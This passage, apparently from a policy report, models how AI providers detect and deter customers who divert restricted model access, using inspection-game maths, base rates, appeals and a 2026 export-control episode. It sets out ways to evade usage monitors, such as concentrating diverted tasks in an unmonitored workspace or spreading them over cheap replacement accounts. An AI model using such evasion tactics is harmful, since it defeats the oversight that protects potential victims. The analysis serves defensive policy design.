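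The incident involved a handful of people, whereas the distillation campaigns involved thousands of accounts. But Anthropic considered this model too dangerous to release to the public, so even a few unapproved users defeated the purpose of the restriction. If one of them had wanted to attack a hospital, the small number of requests would not have made the attack less serious.

### Why detected cases are a lower bound

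The counts Anthropic published in September add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February figure. The increase could reflect more diversion, detection of a larger share of it, or both.

Suppose Anthropic had found 5% of all diverted exchanges in February and 60% in September. The totals would then have been about 320 million and 317 million, so diversion would not have grown. If it had found the same share both times, diversion would have grown twelvefold. These percentages are invented, because no provider has published the share it misses. Anthropic had improved its detection between the two reports, which probably accounts for some of the reported increase.

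A count of detected cases is a lower bound only if the provider has classified them correctly. Proxy networks mix distillation with other customers' requests, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the answers it relayed, so some of the exchanges listed under distillation may never have been used to train a model. They would still count as diverted access, since the people behind them had no right to use Claude. The figures are therefore a more reliable minimum for unauthorised use than for copying.

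They also cover only one provider. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese companies took data from variants of GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable because of its stronger safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. A provider that sees fewer attempts on its best model may therefore have pushed them to other models or providers.

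Large-scale distillation is probably the most completely counted kind of diversion, because copying a model this way takes so many answers. Several other kinds are easier to miss. A sale of stored conversations takes place outside the provider's service and leaves nothing in its logs, and a few colleagues sharing a login may not noticeably increase volume. Use through an intermediary or under zero data retention (ZDR) is also harder to count.

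The most undercounted kind of diversion may be an approved customer using the model for an unapproved purpose. A security firm's employee who attacks a stranger's network needs perhaps a few dozen exchanges, which would not stand out in a table covering millions. If the monitor mistakes them for authorised testing, the provider will count them as legitimate use.

Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for its report, so readers can't infer from them which kinds of misuse are common. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Much diverted access may similarly involve people who breach the terms but do harmless work, which gives investigators little reason to examine them closely.

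Anthropic found no malicious use of Fable or Mythos in the hacking cases it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026. Fable's safeguards and the vetting of Mythos customers may well be part of the reason. But finding no cases is weaker evidence of no misuse for Mythos than for Fable, because approved Mythos users are allowed to do work that closely resembles an attack.

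## How much monitoring does it take to deter diversion?

A count of detected cases leaves out customers who considered diverting their access and decided not to risk it. Deterrence matters because a provider can't take back an answer once somebody has misused it. Whether a customer is deterred depends on how likely they are to lose access, how much the loss would hurt, and how much they could gain. The calculations below relate these quantities using illustrative inputs, because no provider has published the real ones.

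### Ten diverted tasks

Suppose a monitor can examine 40% of the security firm's use, and its detector recognises 30% of the diverted tasks it examines. A single diverted task then has a 12% chance of detection (0.4 × 0.3).

The firm's owner wants to divert ten tasks over three months. If she scatters them at random among the firm's honest work, the monitor misses all ten with probability 0.88¹⁰, or about 0.28. So although the monitor has only a 0.12 chance of catching any one diversion, it has a 0.72 chance of catching at least one of the ten.

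She does better by putting all ten tasks in one workspace, a section of the firm's account with its own settings. Suppose the monitor can see 40% of workspaces and she doesn't know which. There is a 60% chance that it sees none of her tasks. If it sees the workspace, it has a 30% chance of recognising each task, so the probability that it recognises at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 0.97. The overall probability of detection is 0.4 × 0.97, or 0.39.

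On average, the monitor recognises 1.2 of the ten tasks under either plan. But with a single workspace, it tends to recognise several or none, and one recognised task is enough for the provider to act.

If the owner knows of a workspace that the monitor can't see, for any of the reasons described earlier, the detection probability is zero.

| | Tasks scattered at random | One workspace, chosen blindly | One workspace, known to be unseen |
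|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage 40%, detector 30% | 72% | 39% | 0% |
| Coverage 40%, detector 60% | 94% | 40% | 0% |
| Coverage 80%, detector 30% | 94% | 78% | 0% |

Doubling the quality of the detector helps a lot when the diverted tasks are scattered, but hardly at all when they are in a single workspace. If that workspace is monitored, the detector is already almost certain to find something, so only more coverage can substantially raise the chance of detection.

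These results assume that the detector has an independent 30% chance of detecting each task. If the ten tasks are all alike and the detector either recognises that kind of task or doesn't, the figure for scattered tasks falls from 72% to about 30%. But repetition can also help the monitor. Brown and colleagues found that people trying to defeat their cross-account monitor reused variants of the same attack, even after switching user names, which gave the monitor more evidence. But an early version of the monitor could lose track of an attack when the attacker renamed files or reworded the task descriptions.

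### When is diversion worth the risk?

Detection deters a customer only if it leads to a loss. Suppose that the loss is revocation, and that the provider revokes access whenever its monitor detects diversion. Divide time into periods of, say, three months, and define:

- w, the value of one period's access to the customer
- g, the extra gain from diverting during one period
- δ, the weight the customer gives to the next period compared with this one
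- p, the chance of revocation after a period in which the customer diverts
- f, the chance of wrongful revocation after a period in which it doesn't

Let V be the total value of access to a customer who always keeps to the terms. It consists of this period's value plus the discounted value of still having access in the next period:

V = w + δ(1 − f)V, so V = w / (1 − δ(1 − f))

A customer who is honest this period can expect w + δ(1 − f)V. One who diverts now and is honest afterwards can expect w + g + δ(1 − p)V. The diversion doesn't pay if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

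g ≤ δ(p − f)V

The right-hand side is the added risk of losing access times the value of what the customer would lose. If p stays the same, diverting in every period is worthwhile for the customer under exactly the same condition.

With w = 1 (so that values are measured in periods of access), δ = 0.9 and f = 0.02, V is 8.5. The threat of revocation can then deter diversion worth up to 5.3 to the owner if she scatters her tasks (p = 0.72), and up to 2.8 if she puts them in one workspace (p = 0.39). If three months of access are worth $20,000 to the firm, these limits are about $107,000 and $56,000. If she uses a workspace that she knows is unseen, diverting doesn't add to her risk of revocation, so the limit is zero and even a small gain is worth taking.

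Solving the condition for coverage shows how much the provider needs. The next table uses the same 30% detector and ten tasks.

| Gain from diversion, in periods of access | Coverage needed if tasks are scattered | Coverage needed if they are in one workspace, chosen blindly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 29% |
| 5 | 35% | 70% |
| 7 | 81% | 97% |

A little monitoring is therefore enough to deter diversion when the customer would gain only modestly from it and can't tell where the monitor is looking. If the customer can tell, the provider has to ensure that no unmonitored part of the customer's use is large enough for the diverted work.

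The same monitor can deter a single diversion but not a series of them. With p = 0.12, the firm won't divert one task unless the gain exceeds 0.76, but ten scattered tasks need a total gain of only 5.3, or 0.53 each. If each task is worth 0.6, the owner would therefore turn down one and accept ten. This is because each further task adds less to the risk of losing access than the one before. A provider could counter this with penalties that grow with the number of diversions, but revocation is all or nothing.

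### What customers learn over time

The condition assumes that p is the same in every period, which may not hold if the provider keeps monitoring the same workspaces. Suppose the owner diverts ten tasks in one workspace and nothing happens. If the monitor had been watching, it would almost certainly have noticed, so the chance that the workspace is visible falls from 40% to about 2%. She can then keep diverting tasks there with very little risk. To prevent this, the provider has to choose the monitored workspaces afresh each period and make sure customers know it does.

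The timing of the penalty also matters. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026), a paper on monitoring, includes a similar calculation for a company supervising an AI agent. A reviewer restricts the agent if a warning appears anywhere in a block of independent signals. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of a restriction is 1 − (3/5)ⁿ for a block of n signals, which is 40% for one signal and 78% for three.

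A longer block makes a restriction more likely but also delays it, and a distant penalty deters less. If each signal takes one period and δ is 0.9, the discounted chance of a restriction is highest at three or four signals and then declines. An AI provider that waits for overwhelming evidence before revoking access faces the same problem, and the customer can keep diverting while it waits. In *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, Rothenstein and Zamir account for this delay by making the inspector's loss grow in proportion to the time between a violation and its detection.

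### Why false positives weaken deterrence

Mistaken revocations hurt honest customers and also weaken deterrence by making honesty less rewarding. They reduce the difference p − f, because a customer who behaves well may lose access anyway. They also reduce V, because access is worth less when the provider might take it away by mistake.

| Chance of wrongful revocation per period (f) | Value of access (V) | Largest gain deterred at p = 0.72 | Largest gain deterred at p = 0.39 |
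|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.02 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.10 | 5.3 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

Most of the loss comes from the fall in V. At f = 0.02, V is 15% lower than it would be without mistakes, while p − f is only 3% to 5% lower than p. V falls more because the customer faces the 2% risk every period.

A provider can therefore catch more diverters and deter fewer. For example, making its detector more sensitive might raise p from 0.39 to 0.50 but also raise f from 0.02 to 0.10. The largest deterred gain would then fall from 2.8 to 1.9, yet the change would look like an improvement to anyone who counted only the diverters caught. *Inspector Leadership* (2009), a book chapter on inspection strategy, notes that avoiding false alarms is clearly in the interest of both the inspector and the inspected party.

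### Most flags can be wrong

When few customers divert, most flags can be false alarms even if the monitor rarely makes mistakes. If 100 of 10,000 customers divert, a monitor with p = 0.39 and f = 0.02 flags 39 of them, along with 198 of the 9,900 honest customers. Only 39 of the 237 flags, or 16%, are correct. A provider that revoked access at every flag would punish about five honest customers for each diverter.

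Catching more diverters doesn't increase the share of correct flags very much. Raising p to 0.72 brings that share to 27%, while cutting f to 0.002 brings it to 66%.

Tests of monitors can hide this problem because they usually contain far more misuse than real traffic does. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge the difference and avoid a standard accuracy measure that depends on how common misuse is. Half of the transcripts in their main set about split-up tasks were harmful. If half of the 10,000 customers were diverters, 95% of the same monitor's flags would be right.

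Pramod and colleagues instead report how much misuse a monitor catches when it is allowed to flag fewer than 10% of harmless transcripts. That is a reasonable way to compare monitors, but 10% would be a very high false-positive rate for revoking accounts. In this example, a provider that wrongly flagged 10% of honest customers each period would flag 990 of them.

A second check before revocation can greatly reduce the number of honest customers who lose access. Suppose reviewers clear 90% of the honest customers whom the monitor flags and confirm 80% of the diverters. About 20 honest customers then lose access instead of 198, and 31 diverters instead of 39. The largest deterred gain falls only from 2.8 to 2.7, because the lower risk of mistaken revocation almost makes up for the diverters who are missed. Reviewers can be this accurate only if they have useful evidence, such as the flagged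 conversation or the client's contract.

Published figures on bans are of little use for estimating f. According to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), the company banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans. No AI Lockout, a campaign about account closures, cites Anthropic's figures for the second half of 2025, when the company received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans.

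Anthropic therefore reversed about 4% of the bans that people appealed in the first period and 3% in the second. The number of successful appeals is a minimum for wrongful bans, since some wrongly banned people may not have appealed or may have lost. Calculating f also requires knowing how many honest customers Anthropic had. Most of these accounts probably belonged to ordinary users, so the figures may not apply to vetted security firms.

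A low share of correct flags can be a sign that deterrence is working. If deterrence halved the number of diverters in the example to 50, only about 9% of flags would be correct. The provider's reviewers would spend more of their time on honest customers, and its managers might wonder whether the reviews were worth the money.

### Will the provider keep checking?

So far, the provider has checked customers at a fixed rate, whatever they do. In practice, it can check less when it finds little diversion, and customers can respond to that. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s and surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

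In the simplest version, a customer chooses whether to divert and the provider chooses whether to audit, neither knowing the other's choice. Suppose an audit costs the provider 1 and always finds diversion, and catching a diverter is worth 50 to the provider. If a share x of customers diverts, an audit brings in 50x on average.

An audit costs 1. When 1% divert, it brings in 0.5, so the provider audits less and diversion becomes safer. When 3% divert, it brings in 1.5, so the provider audits more and diversion becomes riskier. The only equilibrium, where neither side has a reason to change, is at x = 1/50, or 2%, because an audit then brings in exactly what it costs.

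The provider's auditing must likewise leave customers indifferent between diverting and complying. If diversion brings a gain of 2 and an audited diverter loses 8, customers are indifferent when the provider audits 25% of them (2/8). If the provider doubles the penalty to 16, it needs to audit only 12.5% of customers, but the diversion rate stays at 2% because the provider's own costs have not changed. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) gives the general result that the rate of offending is the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for a catch, and the rate of inspection is the gain from offending divided by the penalty.

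If this result applies to AI providers, the cost of an audit matters more than the size of the penalty. If a provider lets customers hold their own records, and investigating a customer therefore costs 5 instead of 1, equilibrium diversion rises from 2% to 10%. If audits still cost 1 but find only 40% of diverters, the expected return from an audit falls from 50 to 20 times the diversion rate, and equilibrium diversion rises to 5%. If catching a paying customer is worth only 10 to the provider, perhaps because it would lose the revenue, diversion settles at 10% even when audits cost 1 and find every diverter.

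The 2% threshold also affects which customers a provider audits. In the base-rate example, 16% of flagged customers are diverters, so auditing them is well worth the cost. Of the 9,763 unflagged customers, 61 (0.6%) are diverters, which is below the threshold. A provider that weighed each audit separately would never audit them, so a diverter who evaded the monitor would also escape audits. Random audits of unflagged customers lose money when considered individually, but they are the main way to put those 61 diverters at risk of being caught, provided that the audits can reach records the monitor doesn't see.

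### Do heavier penalties really make no difference?

The economist Gary Becker suggested in 1968 that the best policy combines very high penalties with a low chance of being caught. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) used a game-theoretic model of criminals and police to challenge the view that heavier penalties reduce crime. Its result depends on several assumptions, most of which other researchers have disputed.

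*Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) reviews the main exchange about whether penalties affect crime. Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen objected that police can announce a policy and stick to it, even when it is no longer the best response to what criminals do. They also objected that people can usually choose how much crime to commit, not just whether to commit any. If police and criminals both choose from a continuous range, penalties affect crime even without a public commitment.

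Franckx then analysed a version in which people choose among several fixed levels of compliance and the inspector can't commit in advance to how often it will check. Small changes in the fines alter how often the inspector checks but not how often people offend, while large changes can alter which offences people commit. For AI access, a much heavier penalty for selling attacks might push some customers towards a lesser breach, such as lending out a login, that the provider considers too minor to investigate. In Franckx's analysis, if an inspection costs more than catching even the worst offender is worth, the inspector never checks and nobody complies, whatever the fine.

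Evidence and more realistic assumptions can also change the result. *Does Punishment Matter?* (Pradiptyo, 2007) rebuilt the payoffs in Tsebelis's game from empirical studies of criminal justice and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers. Chance eventually led all the citizens to make the same choice, and high penalties made it more likely that crime would die out.

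That simulation offers AI providers only limited reassurance. Customers can't easily see how much other customers gain from diversion, so they have little to copy. Also, when there were extremely few inspectors per citizen, the penalty again stopped affecting the outcome. A provider with thousands of customers and a small review team may be closer to that case.

Commitment is probably the most useful of these assumptions to question, since a provider can do something about it. In the example with a gain of 2 and a loss of 8, a provider that credibly promised to audit slightly more than 25% of customers would deter all of them. Diversion would fall from 2% to nothing with almost the same amount of auditing as before. With such a promise, a heavier penalty would also help, because the provider could deter everyone with fewer audits.

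The promise to continue auditing is hard to keep because audits that deter diversion find no one diverting access, so somebody will eventually propose cutting the audit budget. A provider could make the promise more believable by publishing the number of audits or paying an outside firm to carry them out.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studies an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over many periods. The person under inspection can count the visits, while the inspector learns nothing about periods without one. If the inspector commits to a suitable random schedule, that person obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. The schedule doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, which is convenient for a provider that doesn't know.

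Suppose a provider can audit the security firm in only three months out of twelve. If a caught violation ends the game but brings no further penalty, von Stengel's solution makes every combination of three months equally likely. But if the third audit comes in September, the firm knows it won't be audited again until the new year. The provider could avoid this by giving each month an independent 25% chance of an audit, although the number of audits would then vary from year to year. It could also keep the audits secret, but only if it already has the records, because asking for a client's contract would reveal the audit.

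### Where revocation fails as a penalty

The threat of revocation can't deter a customer who won't need access in the future. If the firm wants a powerful model only for a single large project, δ is effectively zero, and so is the right-hand side of the deterrence condition. Even with a 50% chance that the customer will still need access next period (δ = 0.5), the largest gain deterred at p = 0.72 drops from 5.3 to 0.7.

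A deposit would give such a customer something to lose. If the deposit were 10 and diversion raised the chance of forfeiting it by 0.37, the expected loss from diversion would be 3.7, even for a customer with no interest in future access. The provider would have to hold the deposit long enough to discover the diversion, and honest customers would have to accept some risk of losing theirs by mistake. An indemnity like the one in OpenAI's terms might have a similar effect, but only if somebody traced the harm to the customer.

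Revocation can't deter diversion when the gain is too large. Even if detection were certain (p = 1), the customer would lose only its future access, which in the example is worth about 7.5 periods of access, or roughly $150,000 for the firm whose access is worth $20,000 every three months. Better monitoring therefore wouldn't deter a criminal who expects to make a million dollars from one attack. The provider would have to block the attack or rely on the threat of prosecution.

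Distillation is especially hard to deter this way. A company that copies a model's abilities gains a product it can sell and has less need for the original. Distillation therefore increases g while reducing the value of the access that the provider can take away.

The condition also assumes that a customer who loses its account can't easily get another. If a new account costs the equivalent of 0.1 periods of access, the customer loses at most 0.1 from revocation, however valuable the service is. At p = 0.72, the expected penalty is then only 0.07. The customer can reduce the loss from each detection further by spreading ten tasks across ten cheap accounts. The provider still has a 72% chance of noticing at least one task, but the customer loses only 1.2 accounts on average and can keep using the others.

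Proxy networks that replace their banned accounts already operate in much this way, so large numbers of bans are poor evidence of deterrence. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to the January edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The July edition (2026) reports 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many. As with the distillation counts, better detection may explain part of the increase, and some people may have been banned repeatedly. The total isn't a count of harmful use either, since Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban.

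Identity checks keep out some dishonest applicants, and they also make losing access a more serious penalty, because a banned firm can't just register again under a new email address. It would need another company with its own documents, staff and history of security work. A vetted customer that is banned may therefore lose close to the full value of access, while an anonymous one may lose almost nothing. Monitoring with the same probability of detection could deter the vetted customer and have no effect on the anonymous one.

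The person who diverts access may not be the one who loses it. When an employee of the security firm uses the model for a private attack, he keeps the gain and the firm loses its access. He risks his job and possibly prosecution, but the provider controls neither. The threat of revocation still gives the firm's owner a reason to watch him, but its effect then depends on how well the firm monitors him.

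## When should access be granted if some diversion is certain?

Some diversion will occur despite vetting, monitoring and the threat of revocation. A provider could prevent it entirely only by turning away every customer, including honest ones. A provider that grants access therefore has to decide how much diversion to accept for the sake of the approved use.

### The break-even share

Treat one customer's use over three months as one unit, and define:

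- B, the benefit of a unit of approved use
- H, the harm of a diverted unit
- m, the share of that harm that would not have happened anyway
- ℓ, the share of units that customers divert

An average unit then brings a benefit of (1 − ℓ)B and an added harm of ℓmH. Granting access does more good than harm if:

(1 − ℓ)B > ℓmH, or equivalently ℓ < B / (B + mH)

Suppose B = 1 and H = 20, so a diverting customer does twenty times as much harm as an honest one does good. If half of that harm would have happened anyway (m = 0.5), the limit is 1/11, or 9%. If 90% of it would have happened anyway (m = 0.1), the limit rises to 33%.

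These quantities cover effects on everyone, including the owner of a network that a customer attacks. A provider that considers only its revenue and legal risk will choose a different limit. H is an average over all diverters. The contractor who borrows a login for lawful jobs counts towards ℓ but adds almost nothing to H.

B should include only what honest customers gain beyond what they could get from another model. People who favour wide access often argue that m is small because a criminal could use another model instead, and honest customers could use that model too. The table keeps H at 20 and varies how much of the benefit and the harm depends on this particular model.

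| Benefit that other models can't provide (B) | Share of harm that other models can't cause (m) | Highest acceptable diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1% |

A substitute that replaces the same share of the benefit and the harm does not change the limit. A substitute makes access easier to justify only if it is more useful to criminals than to customers. That may be true of some downloadable models. For example, the security firm's clients might forbid it to use a model from an unfamiliar foreign developer, but a criminal would not face that restriction.

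### From caught diversion to total diversion

A provider doesn't know ℓ. It knows how many diverters it has caught, and has to divide that number by the detection probability to estimate the total. Suppose it has confirmed diversion by 3% of its customers, and the limit is 9%. Total diversion is 7.7% if its monitor catches 39% of diverters, but 15% if the monitor catches only 20%. The estimate crosses the limit at a detection probability of 33%, so the same confirmed cases could justify either continuing the programme or closing it, depending on the detection probability.

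False positives can make this estimate too high. If the 3% are flags that nobody has confirmed, some of them are honest customers. With a false-positive rate of f and a detection probability of p, the corrected estimate is:

ℓ = (flagged share − f) / (p − f)

At f = 0.02, this gives 2.7% if p is 0.39 and 5.6% if p is 0.2, both under the limit. At f = 0.03, honest customers alone would produce that many flags, so the provider would have no evidence of diversion.

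A provider can measure its detection probability by setting up test accounts that break the terms and counting how many the monitor catches. This works only for the kinds of diversion the testers think of. Another method, which biologists use to count wild animals, compares two separate lists. Suppose the monitor finds 30 diverting customers, tip-offs and contract checks find 20, and six customers are on both lists. The monitor found six of the 20 customers found by other means, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all diverters, there are about 100. The true number is probably higher, because careless diverters are likely to be on both lists and careful ones on neither.

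Random audits may be a cheaper way to check that diversion is below the limit. If 9% of customers were diverting, the chance that 32 customers picked at random would all be honest is just under 5%, so 32 thorough audits that find nothing are fairly good evidence that diversion is below the limit. If audits catch only 40% of the diverters they examine, the provider needs 81. A programme with hundreds of corporate customers could manage either number. The main weakness is that an owner who forges her clients' contracts may pass every audit.

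### Rare disasters

An average harm of 20 could mean that every diverter does moderate damage, or that nearly all do no damage and one does an enormous amount. The break-even formula gives the same answer in both cases.

Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, of whom 5% divert. The average added harm per diverter (mH) is still 10, but all of it comes from a 1 in 20,000 chance per period that a diverter causes a disaster with a harm of 200,000. The programme passes the test, with 9,500 of benefit per period against 5,000 of expected harm. But the chance of a disaster is 2.5% in each period and 39% over five years, and one disaster would cancel the benefits of 21 periods.

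Experience won't reveal the danger in time, either. If the real risk is 1 in 2,000 per diverter, the added harm averages 100 and the limit falls to 1%, so the provider should never have opened the programme. The programme would still have a 37% chance of getting through its first year without a disaster, and its managers would probably take that as a sign that the safeguards worked.

The formula also assumes that benefits can make up for harms. That is reasonable when the harm is a few days of lost business, which insurance can cover, but much less so when many people die, because those people get nothing from the time security firms save. A provider could block help with the worst uses for nearly everybody, even when the average benefit exceeds the average harm, and apply the break-even test to the remaining uses.

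Irreversible harm is a reason to wait if the provider expects to learn more soon, because the provider can still admit the security firm next month but can't take back an attack program it has already supplied. However, waiting can cause irreversible harm too. If criminals break into a hospital through a weakness that the firm would have found with the model, granting access afterwards doesn't help the hospital.

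### How far behind are downloadable models?

The size of m depends partly on how soon a criminal could get similar help from a model that anyone can download. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, as measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of the average lag was three months.

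Hacking skill is more relevant to the security firm. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from June, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October 2026, gives a newer estimate of six to seven months for hacking, based on GLM-5.3.

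The October figure doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened again, because the two organisations use different tests. AISI also considers its result on the simulated networks weaker evidence than its result on the short tasks, because the network result comes from fewer tests. Those networks have no human defenders, and AISI thinks it slightly underestimated what the downloadable models can do.

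A six-month lag can mean a low m for attacks on neglected systems and a high m for attacks on well-maintained ones. If a criminal wants to attack a payroll system that nobody will repair for years, he can wait for a downloadable model, so refusing him access mostly delays the harm. If he wants to exploit a weakness that the owner will fix next week, the weakness will be gone before he can get such a model, and m is close to 1.

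The most powerful abilities may also take longer to spread. Claude Mythos Preview came out on 7 April 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, a downloadable equivalent would arrive between August and November. AISI warns that its results don't show whether open models will repeat the recent jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model on hacking at its release, but well below the best closed American models. AISI and CAISI later jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 weaknesses found in Chrome's V8 engine. According to The Decoder, it did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

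For routine attacks, a criminal may prefer a downloadable model anyway. AISI estimated that a long run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but it complied when the testers asked again.

Counting other companies' models as substitutes creates a further problem. Suppose two providers offer equally capable models and each estimates m at 0.1 because criminals could turn to the other, so each accepts diversion of up to 33%. If both tightened their controls, m might be 0.5 and the limit 9%. Each provider's estimate is correct given what the other does, but together they allow far more harm than either would accept if it were the only supplier.

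### Responses short of refusal

A provider that finds too much diversion has many options besides closing the programme. The table suggests what evidence would justify each one. The first three rows apply to a whole programme and the rest to a particular customer.

| Response | Evidence that would justify it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a weaker model | Tests show that it does most of the approved work | Some defenders lose the help they most need |
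| Admit fewer customers | Estimated diversion is over the limit, mainly because of one identifiable group | Honest members of that group lose access |
| Give defenders a limited head start | The ability is new to attackers, and defenders can repair weaknesses before it spreads | Repairs may take longer than the head start lasts |
| Monitor more closely | Odd activity that approved work could explain | Privacy, and the cost of reviewing it |
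| Warn the customer | A confirmed breach that did little harm and looks careless | A dishonest customer learns what the monitor noticed |
| Narrow the scope | The problem involves one user, one project or one kind of task | The customer may move the work elsewhere in its account |
| Suspend access | Signs of a stolen key or an attack in progress | Legitimate work stops while the provider investigates |
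| Reinstate access | The customer has proved consent, replaced the key or removed the person responsible | The provider may believe a false explanation |

Admitting fewer customers can greatly reduce diversion if the diverters are concentrated in one group. Suppose 3% of 700 established companies divert and 25% of 300 newer applicants do. Overall diversion is 9.6%, just over the limit. Excluding the newer applicants lowers it to 3%, but shuts out 225 honest customers along with 75 diverters. If the provider could find out what distinguishes the diverters from the honest applicants, it would do better to exclude applicants on that basis.

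A head start is useful only if defenders act on it. Project Glasswing's partners found vulnerabilities much faster than anybody fixed them, so six months might be enough to find a vulnerability but not to fix it everywhere. A sensible end date for the restriction would depend on how many vulnerabilities have been fixed and on how downloadable models perform in tests. Once criminals can get the same ability for free, continuing the restriction mostly hurts customers.

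The break-even formula also applies to a single flagged customer. With B = 1 and mH = 10, cutting off a customer prevents more harm than it causes if the chance that the customer is diverting exceeds 9%. In the previous section's example, 16% of flagged customers were diverters, so the formula would support cutting off every flagged customer, even though about five out of six were honest.

A flag may be enough to justify a short suspension if an attack seems to be under way, but the provider should wait for a review before revoking access permanently. An honest customer suspended for a week loses about a thirteenth of what it would lose in three months, and a review during that week can clear most of the honest customers. With the reviewers from the earlier example, 61% of the customers still under suspicion after the review would be diverters. If nothing seems urgent, closer monitoring harms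 the customer less than either suspension or revocation.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, that could help a provider choose among these responses. It scores each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The first criterion is close to m. Anthropic would begin countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class. The same criteria would suit diversion quite well, since a borrowed login that gives someone routine coding help deserves a milder response than one that gives them a new kind of weapon.

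### What appeals can do

Someone at the security firm may know within five minutes that a flagged attack was a paid test, and an appeal gives the firm a way to prove it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. OpenAI's August terms contain no right of appeal, which leaves the question of recourse open.

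Appeals protect honest customers and can strengthen deterrence. In the earlier example of an oversensitive monitor, the provider revoked access for 50% of diverters and 10% of honest customers each period, and could deter diversion worth up to 1.9 periods of access. Suppose appeals quickly restore access for 80% of the honest customers who lost it and, by mistake, 20% of the diverters. Then only 40% of diverters and 2% of honest customers lose access lastingly each period, and the provider can deter diversion worth up to 2.9 periods of access.

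That depends on how quickly the provider decides the appeal, because if the firm wins after three months, its clients may have hired somebody else. The provider could limit the damage by letting the firm use a weaker model in the meantime, stating the reason for the suspension, and giving the appeal to a reviewer who did not make the original decision. But a dishonest customer would learn from detailed reasons how to avoid the monitor, so the provider might identify the conversations at issue without explaining how it found them.

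Anthropic reversed 3% to 4% of appealed bans, according to its published counts. The low rate could mean that the company makes few mistakes or that honest people have trouble proving their bans were mistaken, so it doesn't show whether appeals work well.

### A condition that nobody could check

In June 2026, the American government imposed a condition that Anthropic could not check. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before it exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), which carries Bloomberg's report on the letter, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

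The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about diversion. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the rule lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick gave this risk as his reason.

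The rule concerns particular users in particular countries, but the order covered foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would have to disable both models for all customers. Anthropic later explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

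The security firm's account shows where the company is registered, and a network address suggests where a tester is sitting, but neither reveals the tester's citizenship. Even citizenship would not have been enough, because the legal definition of a foreign person excludes foreigners who are lawful residents of the United States. Anthropic would have needed documents from every user and a way to check that the person who supplied them was the one typing. The order also allowed no leakage, so Anthropic would have been in breach even if it had excluded 99% of foreign users.

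Access came back in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had assessed "diversion risks" and that Lutnick could change the list at any time. Anthropic could comply with this version because it had to identify an organisation's account rather than each user's nationality.

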